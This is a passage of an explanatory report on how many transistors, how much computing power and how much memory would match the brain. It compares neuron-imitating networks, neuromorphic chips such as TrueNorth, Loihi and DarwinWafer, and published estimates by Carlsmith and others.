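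The answer also depends on how precisely the neuron's behavior must be predicted. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a two-layer network was enough for Poirazi and Mel in 2003, when they wanted to predict only a neuron's average firing rate. There may also be no single correct size for the replacement, because a designer can use more, simpler units. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) reports such a trade-off between the number of artificial neurons in a network and the complexity of each, for a fixed total number of parameters.

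### Simulating a part and replacing it

A detailed simulation of a neuron solves thousands of equations for the currents through its membrane. An artificial neural network that only reproduces the cell's output needs far less computation. An early abstract of *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* estimated the reduction at a factor of about 2,000, even with an oversized network. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* reports a factor of more than 1,000 for a group of 50 cells and predicts 100,000 for a group of 5,000.

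The same gap exists for transistors. Chip designers simulate them with models that have hundreds of parameters, and they calculate the currents at many moments within one clock cycle. A computer therefore performs thousands of operations to simulate one transistor switching once, but this doesn't mean that it takes thousands of transistors to replace one. For the same reason, the amount of computation needed to simulate a neuron's chemistry is a poor guide to T.

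The analogy is limited, though, because engineers designed the transistor to be a switch, so they know which of its properties matter and suppress the rest. Neurons evolved without any pressure to keep their function separate from their chemistry, so a detail that looks like noise might turn out to be useful. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) observed that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than that it is strictly required. The imitation experiments have the same bias, because they can show that a smaller network is enough for one cell, but even a failed attempt doesn't prove that a larger one is necessary.

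### One circuit for many neurons

Because transistors switch about a billion times a second and neurons fire at most a few hundred times, one circuit can serve many neurons in turn. The table below estimates how much hardware this saves. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers takes roughly 5,000 NAND gates, or 20,000 transistors. If it completes a billion multiplications a second, each neuron needs only a fraction of the circuit. The network models use each weight about once per millisecond, and Lynn's model once every 30 milliseconds.

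| Model of the neuron | Weights | Multiplications per second | Multiplier transistors per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynn's additive model, mouse hippocampus | 214 | 7,000 | 0.14 |
| Spieler and colleagues, with branches | 8,104 | 8 million | 160 |
| Spieler and colleagues, without branches | 53,000 | 53 million | 1,100 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues | 9.2 million | 9.2 billion | 184,000 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of more than a million. The models were built to answer somewhat different questions, but all are serious attempts to describe what a pyramidal neuron or one of its neighbours does. At the bottom of the range, Son's single transistor per neuron would be more than enough for the multiplications.

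It would not be enough for the memory, which sharing doesn't reduce. Storing the strengths of 9,300 synapses takes 25,000 transistors or more, even in DRAM, so the memory needs more transistors than the multipliers in every row except the last. The network's own weights need not add much, because neurons of the same type can share them. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) describes one network that represents all the modelled human neurons of a given type, although it responds to injected currents and not to thousands of separate synapses.

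### A thousand transistor operations per spike

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superhuman AI, uses the difference in speed between transistors and neurons to estimate how much faster a machine could think. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that it takes "1,000 transistor operations to do the work of a single neural spike". At a billion operations a second, a transistor would then do the work of a million spikes a second. An unusually fast neuron produces about 100 spikes a second, so they conclude that a machine could run human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster.

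Critics on social media called this an egregious error, and the argument moved to the forum LessWrong. One critic there objected that a single transistor operation does very little. If a neuron has 1,000 synapses and each needs one multiplication per spike, the work involves up to 20 million transistors rather than 1,000, and the critic would not rule out billions.

So the book's number is far too low if taken literally. A defender replied that it referred to 1,000 steps in sequence, or clock cycles, with any number of transistors working at each step. One critic who had called the claim false then withdrew the objection and described the argument as "directionally correct". The critic who had mentioned billions accepted that this reading made sense, but noted that it no longer treats transistors and neurons as roughly equal.

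The defender's reading holds up fairly well even for the most demanding model. Each of the seven layers in the network of Beniaguev and colleagues multiplies its inputs by its weights, all at once if there are enough multipliers, and then adds up the results. A circuit that adds numbers in pairs can total 100,000 of them in 17 rounds, so each layer takes at most about 18 steps in sequence, and all seven take about 126. At 8 clock cycles per step, that is about 1,000 cycles, or a microsecond at 1 GHz. The network has to do this for every millisecond of the neuron's activity, so it would run about 1,000 times faster than the neuron, not 10,000. A simpler model could reach 10,000.

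The speed requires more transistors. With a separate multiplier for each of its 9.2 million weights, the network would need 184 billion transistors, more than one of Rubin's two dies contains. Other neurons could use the multipliers while the first neuron's sums finished, and about 1,000 neurons could share the circuit this way. That still leaves 184 million transistors per neuron, 1,000 times as many as in the table, though the neurons would run 1,000 times faster. A designer can use the speed of transistors to reduce the hardware or to run faster than the brain, but a forecaster who counts it towards both is double-counting.

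Memory also limits how fast a chip can simulate neurons. For 7,000 neurons all connected to one another, working out one round of spikes means multiplying a 7,000 by 7,000 table of connection strengths by a list of which neurons fired, which takes 49 million multiplications. NVIDIA's H100 can do those in well under a microsecond, but at 16 bits each the strengths fill 98 megabytes, and reading them from memory at 3.35 terabytes per second takes 29 microseconds. The LessWrong commenter who proposed this example calculated about a millisecond, which is too long because the commenter multiplied two full tables of that size. At 29 microseconds per round, the H100 would be about 340 times faster than neurons that fire 100 times a second, which take 10 milliseconds per round. If the neurons fired only once a second on average, about 1% of them would be active in any round. A program that skipped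 the silent ones could read far less and might approach the book's factor of 10,000, for 7,000 very simple neurons on a chip with 80 billion transistors.

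## How many transistors do chips built from artificial neurons actually use?

Estimates of T, the number of transistors that do one neuron's work, can draw on chips as well as biology. Since the 1980s, engineers have worked on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits are organised as neurons and synapses, with the neurons communicating by spikes. Dividing the number of transistors on a chip by the number of neurons gives a value of T achieved in silicon, though only for the kind of neuron on that chip.

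IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, is the best-known example. According to History of Information, it has 5.4 billion transistors, 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses, and is built on a 28 nm process. That is 5,400 transistors per neuron, or about 21 per synapse.

The number of transistors per neuron is low partly because a TrueNorth neuron has only 256 synapses, compared with about 9,300 per neuron in the cubic millimetre of mapped human cortex. At 21 transistors per synapse, a neuron with 9,300 synapses would need about 200,000 transistors. About 86,000 TrueNorth chips would have as many neurons as a brain, but 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 390,000 chips, which would contain 2 × 10¹⁵ transistors in total.

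That number is large but not absurd, since about 6,300 of NVIDIA's Rubin packages, or 87 racks, contain as many transistors. If cooling were not a problem, the silicon would fit in a skull, because thinned N2 chips would fit 55 transistors into the space around one synapse and TrueNorth uses only 21 per synapse.

So a neuron's share of silicon can hold a TrueNorth neuron, but that neuron leaves out most of the biology. It is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total drain away over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. *BrainFreeze* compares neuromorphic systems and puts this at about five arithmetic operations per update. It also lists TrueNorth's synapses as storing one bit each and being unable to learn while the chip runs. The smallest network mentioned earlier that imitates a simulated cortical neuron, including its dendrites, has 8,104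 parameters.

### Loihi and the largest machines

Intel's first Loihi chip has 2.07 billion transistors on 60 mm², with up to 130,000 neurons and 130 million synapses, according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024). That is about 16,000 transistors per neuron and 16 per synapse. Its successor, Loihi 2, has 1 million neurons and up to 120 million synapses, according to *Adding numbers with spiking neural circuits on neuromorphic hardware* (2025). Intel reports that it has 2.3 billion transistors on 31 mm², or 2,300 per neuron and 19 per synapse.

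Between the two chips, the number of transistors per neuron fell sevenfold, while the number per synapse rose slightly. Designers can add neurons with few extra transistors by sharing circuits among them, so the count per synapse is the better guide to what a brain-sized machine would need. That count was between 16 and 21 on all three chips, although their manufacturing processes range from 28 nm to Intel 4.

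Higher transistor density has reduced the chip area needed per synapse. TrueNorth fits 0.6 million synapses in a square millimetre, Loihi fits 2.2 million, and Loihi 2 fits 3.9 million. A system with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 168 square metres of TrueNorth chips or 26 square metres of Loihi 2 chips.

The table below adds the largest recent systems. Hala Point is Intel's cabinet of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) reports that it has up to 1 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Zhejiang University in China built two machines from its Darwin3 chip. DarwinWafer has 64 chips bonded to a single wafer-sized piece of silicon (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *DarwinWafer*). Darwin Monkey is a cabinet of 960 chips. Pereira (2025), in *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer*, says it simulates billions of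 neurons on as much power as a household uses. BrainScaleS is a German research system with analogue neurons.

| System | Process | Silicon | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Neuron model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 28 nm | 430 mm² | 1 million | 256 million | 0.06 to 0.1 W | integrate-and-fire, one-bit synapses |
| Loihi 2 | Intel 4 | 31 mm² | 1 million | 120 million | about 2 W | programmable, simple |
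| Hala Point | Intel 4 | 1,152 chips | 1 billion | 128 billion | up to 2.6 kW | same as Loihi 2 |
| BrainScaleS | 180 nm | one 20 cm wafer | 197,000 | 44 million | about 1 kW | richer integrate-and-fire, analogue |
| DarwinWafer | 22 nm | 64 chips on a 30 cm wafer | 150 million | 6.4 billion | 100 W | programmable, simple |
| Darwin Monkey | 22 nm | 960 chips | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 2 kW | same as DarwinWafer |
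| JUBIS (SpiNNaker2) | 22 nm | 4,320 chips | about 660 million | depends on software | – | any, in software |

SpiNNaker2, the chip in the last row, doesn't fit the pattern because it has no neuron circuits. Its 152 small Arm processors, the kind found in phones and appliances, run neurons as software. The JUBIS system at the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany has 656,640 of these processors, according to *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026). The table uses an assumed 1,000 neurons per processor, the figure that *Integration of nanoscale memristor synapses in neuromorphic computing architectures* (Indiveri, Linares-Barranco and colleagues, 2013) gives for the original SpiNNaker when the synapses are simple. A processor can run fewer neurons if they are more complicated, so SpiNNaker2 has no fixed count of transistors per neuron.

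None of these machines has close to as many synapses as a brain. Matching a brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, drawing up to 2 megawatts, or 15,600 DarwinWafers, drawing 1.6 megawatts. The gap is larger in synapses than in neurons because each artificial neuron has fewer synapses than a brain's: an average of 128 in Hala Point and 43 in DarwinWafer.

The power estimates are probably too high for a machine whose neurons fire as rarely as the brain's. Zhu and colleagues measured 4.9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per synaptic operation. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses received one spike a second, synaptic operations would use about 490 W. Most of the 1.6 megawatts would therefore go to activity well above the brain's or to circuits that draw power regardless of activity, and engineers could reduce both. TrueNorth already uses much less power. Each chip drew 63 milliwatts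 while analysing video, so 390,000 of them would use 25 kW, not counting the equipment that connects them.

### Where the transistors go

TrueNorth, a digital neuromorphic chip, has 4,096 cores, each with 256 neurons and one circuit that updates them in turn. *Design Space Exploration of Hardware Spiking Neurons for Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that each core has 12.75 kilobytes of SRAM. At six transistors per bit, that memory uses about 630,000 of the core's 1.3 million transistors. Nearly two-thirds of the bits record which of the core's 256 inputs connect to which neurons. The rest, about 150 bits per neuron, store each neuron's settings, its current state and the destination of its spikes.

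In the first Loihi, memory takes an even larger share. Its 33 megabytes of SRAM account for about 1.6 billion of its 2.07 billion transistors.

Loihi's memory also limits how precisely it can store the strengths of its synapses. Its 33 megabytes amount to two bits for each of its 130 million synapses, and that memory also has to hold everything else the chip stores. Loihi 2 has a similar limit. Its synapses can have 8-bit strengths, but storing 120 million separate 8-bit strengths would take 5.8 billion transistors, more than twice as many as the chip has. Neither chip can have both the maximum number of synapses and precise strengths unless many synapses share the same stored value.

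This matters for T because estimates of how much a real synapse stores range from about 2.7 to 4.7 bits. Giving each TrueNorth synapse that much memory instead of one bit would increase its transistor count from 21 to between 31 and 43. That is still below 55, but it leaves little silicon for the neuron's other functions.

Learning also needs circuits and memory. Under a common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse becomes stronger if its input neuron fired just before the receiving neuron, and weaker if it fired just after. The chip therefore has to track when both neurons last fired, and write new strengths as well as read old ones. Indiveri and colleagues noted that on SpiNNaker, which handles learning in software, learning synapses reduce the number of neurons each processor can run in real time. TrueNorth's count of 21 transistors per synapse doesn't include any circuits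 or memory for learning.

The remaining transistors carry spikes between neurons. *Darwin3* (2023) describes a chip of 576 tiles, each with its own router, a small circuit that passes messages to neighbouring tiles. The previous section's estimate of T included only the memory and arithmetic for a single neuron, so it left out routing.

### Reaching thousands of neurons on a flat chip

An axon in the cortex can branch in any direction and form thousands of synapses along the way. A chip has one layer of transistors with a limited number of wiring layers above it, and two wires on the same layer can't cross without touching.

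Designers arrange synapses in a grid called a crossbar. Input wires run across it, the neurons' wires run down it, and a synapse sits at each crossing. The grid is compact, but the number of crossings grows with the square of the number of neurons. A single grid connecting a million neurons to each other would have a trillion crossings, and most would be unused, because real neurons connect to only a small fraction of the others.

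TrueNorth avoids this by using 4,096 small grids, which reduces the number of crossings by a factor of about 4,000. But a spike can go to only one grid, so each neuron reaches at most 256 others. A neuron with 9,300 targets would need at least 37 copies, which would use up neurons meant for other purposes.

Most designs send spikes between grids over shared wires. When a neuron fires, the chip sends a short message containing that neuron's address, and circuits at the other end look up which synapses should receive it. Hasler and Marr (2013), in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems*, explain that one wire can serve many neurons because an on-chip signal arrives in less than a nanosecond, while they estimate that a cortical neuron fires only once every two seconds. Silicon's speed thus helps make up for the limited room for wiring on a flat chip, but the lookup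 requires still more memory.

Sending signals farther also takes more energy. Hasler and Marr estimated that sending one bit across a chip takes 0.12 picojoules and sending it to a neighbouring chip takes 31. Sending an 8-bit address across a circuit board takes about 2,000. If a machine had to handle 10¹² spikes a second and could use only 1 W for messages across a board, just 0.05% of its spikes could travel that far. Their design therefore works only if nearly all connections are local. They thought this reasonable because more than 90% of cortical neurons send their output to nearby cells.

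Zhu and colleagues designed DarwinWafer to avoid circuit boards. They argued that communication between separately packaged chips is orders of magnitude worse than communication within a chip, and that a human-scale machine built from such chips would need tens of thousands of them. That number is right for neurons, since 86 billion would fit on about 37,000 Darwin3 chips, but 10¹⁴ synapses would need a million chips.

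Zhu and colleagues tested the wafer by simulating a mouse brain with 9.5 million neurons, roughly a tenth of the real number, and 500 million synapses. The simulation ran on 32 chips with room for 75 million neurons and 3.2 billion synapses. Its connections matched the original map only moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.645, where 1 is a perfect match. A much smaller zebrafish model scored 0.896. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the complexity of mammalian brains could explain the difference. The chips had plenty of unused capacity, so too few total synapses is unlikely to be the reason.

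### Synapses lost on the BrainScaleS wafer

*Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (Vogginger and Mayr, 2026) examines what happens when software assigns a model's neurons and synapses to circuits on the wafer. The software sometimes has to drop a synapse because its input can't reach any available circuit, which can happen even when the machine is half empty.

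The wafer has 384 identical blocks, each with 512 neuron circuits and 114,688 synapse circuits. A neuron circuit can receive only 224 inputs, but users can join up to 64 circuits into one neuron with 14,336 inputs, more than the average neuron receives in the mapped piece of cortex. If every neuron were that large, the wafer would hold about 3,000 neurons instead of 197,000.

Vogginger and Mayr tested networks in which any two neurons have the same chance of being connected. With 10,000 neurons and a 1% chance of connection, the software lost more than 10% of the synapses, even though such a network has only about 1 million synapses and the wafer has 44 million. With a 5% chance, losses began at around 4,000 neurons and passed 25% at 10,000.

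The hardware had too few switches. Spikes from up to 64 neurons share a wire, which must connect to a driver, a circuit that feeds incoming spikes to two rows of synapses. Each block has 224 drivers, but only one in eight of the possible switches between wires and drivers exists. If all the drivers a wire can reach are taken, the block loses every synapse from the neurons on that wire. Without this problem, by the study's calculation, the 1% network could have grown to about 13,000 neurons with almost no losses.

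Better software may recover some of these synapses, since the tests used the first generation of the mapping program. Hardware changes are harder. Adding switches could weaken the signals. Having each synapse recognise a longer address would let the software place more connections, but each synapse would need two more memory cells and two more comparison circuits, so fewer would fit. The successor chip, BrainScaleS-2, uses the longer address. Its designers moved to a 65 nm process, where the extra circuits take less room, but they haven't built it as a wafer.

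Random networks are a severe test because they lack the local clustering found in a brain. A model with mostly short connections might lose less. Even so, the results mean that a chip's advertised number of synapses is an upper limit, and multiplying it by the number of chips will overestimate the size of the brain model that the machine can run.

### Hasler and Marr's silicon cortex

Hasler and Marr nevertheless concluded in 2013 that a useful machine the size of a human brain was technically within reach and mainly required money and people. Their roadmap is the strongest case for a small T because it needs just one transistor per synapse.

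In this analogue design, each synapse is a floating-gate transistor, the device used in flash memory, which holds electric charge on an isolated piece of conductor for years. The amount of charge sets how much current flows, so the same transistor stores the synapse's strength and multiplies the signal by it. A digital chip needs thousands of transistors for one multiplication. Hasler and Marr expected the analogue version to have 7 to 10 bits of precision. The circuit that produces spikes takes another six or seven transistors.

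The original paper's projections are for a 10 nm process, which nobody was manufacturing in 2013. Accounts of the roadmap sometimes describe a silicon cortex, built from transistors already in production, that would occupy less than a cubic metre and run on 100 W, but neither figure appears in the paper.

The volume is a fair inference from Hasler and Marr's design. They proposed stacks of 30 chips, with 100 stacks on a board 30 cm square, and calculated that 100 boards would be enough. At 3 cm per board, these would take up about a quarter of a cubic metre. They based the figure of 100 boards on 300,000 chips with 3 million neurons each, or nearly 10¹² neurons. Their target of 10¹¹ neurons would need only about 33,000 chips.

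By the paper's estimates, the power needed would be about 20 times the figure in circulation, though still impressively low. In its table of possible products, a chip with 3 million neurons uses 50 milliwatts for computation, so 33,000 of them would use 1.7 kW. The paper also estimates that its most efficient circuit could come within about a factor of 100 of the brain's efficiency, which implies roughly 2 kW for work that the brain does on 20 W.

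Both estimates are long extrapolations. Hasler's group had by then built a chip with 30,000 synapses on a 350 nm process, and the roadmap assumes that halving the process label will quadruple the number of neurons per square millimetre. TSMC's figures for whole chips suggest that analogue circuits have not gained density as fast as digital ones. Flash manufacturers stopped shrinking their flat memory cells at around 15 nm and began stacking them in layers instead.

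The authors thought the largest hurdle, rather than construction, was working out which of the brain's computations are worth copying.

A second proposal from the same year would not need denser transistors either. Indiveri and colleagues suggested building synapses from memristors, devices whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. They calculated that a 40 nm process could fit a neuron into a square 10 µm on a side. Wires 100 nm apart would cross 10,000 times above each neuron, with a memristor at every crossing. At that density, 86 billion neurons would need 8.6 square metres of silicon. Loihi 2 would need three times that area for roughly a ninth as many synapses. But the largest array Indiveri's team showed had 256 by 256 devices, and they had to read each one by touching it with the tip of a microscope.

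### What engineers have built since

The largest machines built since 2013 are digital and keep their synapses in ordinary memory. In 2014 IBM and its partners were aiming for a shoebox-sized computer with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would run on 1 kW, according to Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone*. Hala Point has about a tenth of the neurons and a thousandth of the synapses planned for that computer, and can draw more than twice the power.

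*Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, July 2026) describes a Peking University chip that stores data and computes in the same memory array. Its designers say it can model complex brain structures in real time. The headline compares its speed with that of NVIDIA's A100, a processor from 2020. The comparison is evidence that the approach is efficient, but it doesn't show whether anyone can wire up billions of artificial neurons this way.

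Manufacturing capacity seems to be a smaller obstacle than demand. Peddie (2026) reports in *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems* that Sparxity, the German company behind SpiNNaker2, says it has built 70,000 chips. Together the chips have 10.6 million processors. At 1,000 simple neurons per processor, that is enough for about 10 billion neurons, or about an eighth of the number in a human brain. The company has spread the chips among 30 customers and is now expanding into running AI models.

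## How much computing power and memory would match a brain, and do today's machines have it?

An ordinary processor updates neurons in turn, so its ability to match a brain depends on how many operations it performs each second, how much data it can store and how fast it can move that data. Several researchers have estimated these quantities for a brain without relying on transistor density.

### Carlsmith's four methods

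In 2020 Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He measured it in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

Carlsmith's main method, which he called mechanistic, counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance. If 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 operations for each, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He found this range plausible, though his experts were divided, some sympathetic and others more sceptical. He thought the arguments for a lower number were stronger than those for a higher one.

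The functional method takes the computing power that artificial systems need to approximate the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this method less weight, because nobody is sure what else the visual cortex does and the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He took the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is not far too low. Some neural network models of the retina gave higher numbers, but he trusted those even less.

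The limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper bound on its computation. At body temperature, Landauer's limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased, so the brain's 20 W can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, this is also the most operations the brain can perform each second. The fourth method bases its estimate on how much information the brain's parts exchange, and Carlsmith discussed it only briefly.

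He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a brain, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He described these numbers as rough calculations that deserve limited confidence, and warned that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low estimates.

The estimates are for computing power that would be enough, which may be well above the minimum. They assume that memory and data transfer keep up with the arithmetic, so they can't be used on their own to judge whether a particular computer would be adequate. They also assume the right software, which might be very hard to create. Training a program takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations per image but took a billion times as many to train. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer already exceeded his whole range in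 2020, at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but he said explicitly that this didn't mean AI as capable as a brain would arrive soon.

### What a working brain model needs

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, asked instead how much computing it would take to run a neuron-by-neuron model of a whole brain as fast as the brain runs. They considered two levels of detail.

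The simpler level uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The more detailed level divides each neuron into five compartments. It calculates the currents through each compartment's membrane with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a standard description of how sodium and potassium produce a spike. Its synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly with use.

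An integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, and a Hodgkin-Huxley compartment takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. The two neuron columns in the table below assume 40 operations for an integrate-and-fire neuron and 1,000 for each of the five compartments in a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. The last two columns are for the simpler integrate-and-fire level and include synapses. Their mouse and human figures come from the team's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. The fly figures are the human ones scaled down by the number of synapses.

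| Brain | Neurons | Simple neurons alone (FLOP/s) | Five-compartment neurons alone (FLOP/s) | Simple model with synapses (FLOP/s) | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 6 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10¹¹ | about 5 × 10¹² | about 1 GB |
| Mouse | 70 million | 3 × 10¹² | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ | 1 to 2 TB |
| Human | 86 billion | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | about 10¹⁹ | 1,000 to 3,000 TB |

The fly figures are rough, since the same scaling would overshoot the published mouse figure by a factor of two to four. But they fit the finding that a single modern graphics processor (GPU) could simulate a fly's brain at either level of detail. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that the simplest mouse model would need about 20 GPUs and the simplest human model 20,000. At the more detailed level, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that a mouse brain would still need only a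 fairly small cluster. A human brain would need one close in capability to Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

Estimates differ even within this one project. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons assumes that simulating each neuron takes 1 million to 10 million operations per second. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, at most a tenth of the figure in the table.

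The human figure of 10¹⁹ is also 10,000 times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, mainly because of how often the program updates each synapse. Simulations usually update every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. With 10¹⁴ synapses and ten operations per update, the total is 10¹⁹ operations a second. If the program did those ten operations only when a spike arrived, and each synapse received one spike a second, the total would be 10¹⁵.

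Real savings would be smaller, because a synapse's effect lasts for several milliseconds after the spike and the program must track it. Zanichelli and colleagues expected such event-driven programs to cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude. The gain shrinks in dense networks that fire often, and few GPU simulation programs work this way yet.

Both levels of detail leave out hormones, supporting cells and the long-term changes in synapses that underlie learning, so neither model could form a new memory. Nobody knows how much more a faithful model would need. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much of the biology matters. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the requirements as "radically uncertain".

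### The case for 10²⁰ or more

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. This is at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. They judged that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less efficient than a brain in both cost and energy, and would improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years. They therefore gave a 16% chance that by 2043 AI could do a person's work for less than $25 an hour in computing costs. Multiplying this by the probabilities of nine other conditions gave them a 0.4% chance of AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

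Their figure amounts to between 1 and 12 billion operations per second for every neuron. The first network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a cortical neuron needed more, about 18 billion, or 1.6 × 10²¹ operations per second if every neuron in the brain needed the same. But a later design by Spieler and colleagues needed only about a thousandth as many operations for the same task, which would reduce the whole-brain total to 1.4 × 10¹⁸. Most of the brain's neurons are small granule cells, which should need much less computation.

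Energy is another difficulty for the figure of 10²¹ operations a second. A brain running at that rate on 20 W would use 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation, only about seven times the minimum for erasing a single bit. An ordinary digital multiplier has thousands of gates and erases far more than seven bits with each use. Riedel's doubt that the brain works anywhere near this limit applies here too.

The 10²¹ figure might be right for the computing needed to simulate the brain's chemistry, however much computing the brain itself does. But replacing a part of the brain can take far less computing than simulating it.

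Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80% chance that AI would need computing power within four orders of magnitude of their brain estimate, in either direction. Their range therefore starts at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range. The claim that computers are a hundred thousand times less efficient than the brain depends on the same brain estimate. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, most or all of that gap disappears.

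Their argument is about cost, however, so a single large machine doesn't refute it. Colossus, with its 100,000 H100s, has a theoretical peak of over 10²⁰ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. If they are right about the brain, it can match at least the lower estimate for one person, but it would cost far more than $25 an hour.

### How many Rubin packages is that?

NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin list 50 petaFLOP/s (5 × 10¹⁶) per package for running AI models with 4-bit numbers. With the 16-bit numbers that Zanichelli and colleagues assumed, Rubin reaches about 4 petaFLOP/s. Four bits is close to what a synapse seems to store, but a neuron's running total needs more precision, so the lower speed is safer to use.

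| Estimate | FLOP/s | Rubin packages, 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | a quarter of one |
| Carlsmith, top of main range | 10¹⁷ | 25 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, simple human model | 10¹⁹ | 2,500 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 25,000 to 250,000 |

These are peak speeds, which real programs seldom approach. Even so, a single package exceeds Carlsmith's central estimate, and one rack of 72 exceeds the top of his main range.

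The simple human model needs more packages for its memory than for its arithmetic. Each package has 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory chips beside the processor. The model needs 1,000 to 3,000 TB, or between 3,500 and 10,400 packages.

### Storing and reading 10¹⁴ synapses

One byte is enough to store the strength of a synapse, so 10¹⁴ synapses need at least 100 TB. That would fill the memory of about 350 Rubin packages, or roughly five racks. The larger requirement in the brain-model estimate comes to 10 to 30 bytes per synapse, which is reasonable for a program that also has to store each synapse's target neuron and current state. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes.

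SRAM built onto the processor would be much faster. At 38 megabits per square millimetre, the density of the newest processes, 100 TB would cover about 21 square metres, or some 300 wafers. At the rumoured price of $30,000 for an N2 wafer, the silicon would cost about $9 million. That isn't prohibitive, but someone would still have to connect 300 wafers' worth of memory to the circuits that use it.

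A Rubin package can read its memory at 22 TB per second, so it can read all 288 GB about 76 times a second. Packages read their own memory in parallel, so the whole 100 TB store, spread across full packages, can also be read about 76 times a second, or once every 13 milliseconds.

A program that updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds has to read all the synapse data from memory 10,000 times a second. These 350 packages would run it about 130 times slower than a real brain, however fast their arithmetic was. Spreading the data over 130 times as many packages would let the program reach real-time speed, but would leave each package's memory more than 99% empty.

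The arithmetic units would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Each byte read supports one multiplication and one addition, so 22 TB per second allows 44 trillion operations a second, about 1% of the package's 16-bit peak. Companies running AI models partly avoid this problem by reading a number once and using it for many customers' requests. A program simulating one brain can't do this because it uses each synapse only once per step.

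An event-driven program reads only the synapses of neurons that have just fired. At one spike per neuron per second, that is 100 TB per second, little more than 1% of what 350 packages can deliver. But memory delivers data in blocks. An average neuron in this example has about 1,160 synapses, so if they are scattered evenly across the packages, each package holds only three or four. With 64-byte blocks (an illustrative size), the program would fetch about 20 times as much data as it needs. That would use a quarter of the available bandwidth at one spike per neuron per second and exceed it at seven.

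The spikes also have to travel between packages, and with connections scattered like this, nearly every spike must reach every package. If each spike is sent as its neuron's five-byte number, every package receives 430 GB per second. Each node of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, has network links that carry 200 GB per second (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *CerebroSim*). Because the brain's wiring is mostly local, connected neurons could be placed on the same package, which would greatly reduce the traffic.

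The gap between arithmetic speed and memory has been growing for decades. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6 times and the speed of links between chips 1.4 times. Over ten years, those rates multiply arithmetic speed by about 243, memory speed by 10 and link speed by 5. Memory capacity has also lagged behind arithmetic speed. The American supercomputer El Capitan has 42,400 times the arithmetic speed of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

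### The largest simulations so far

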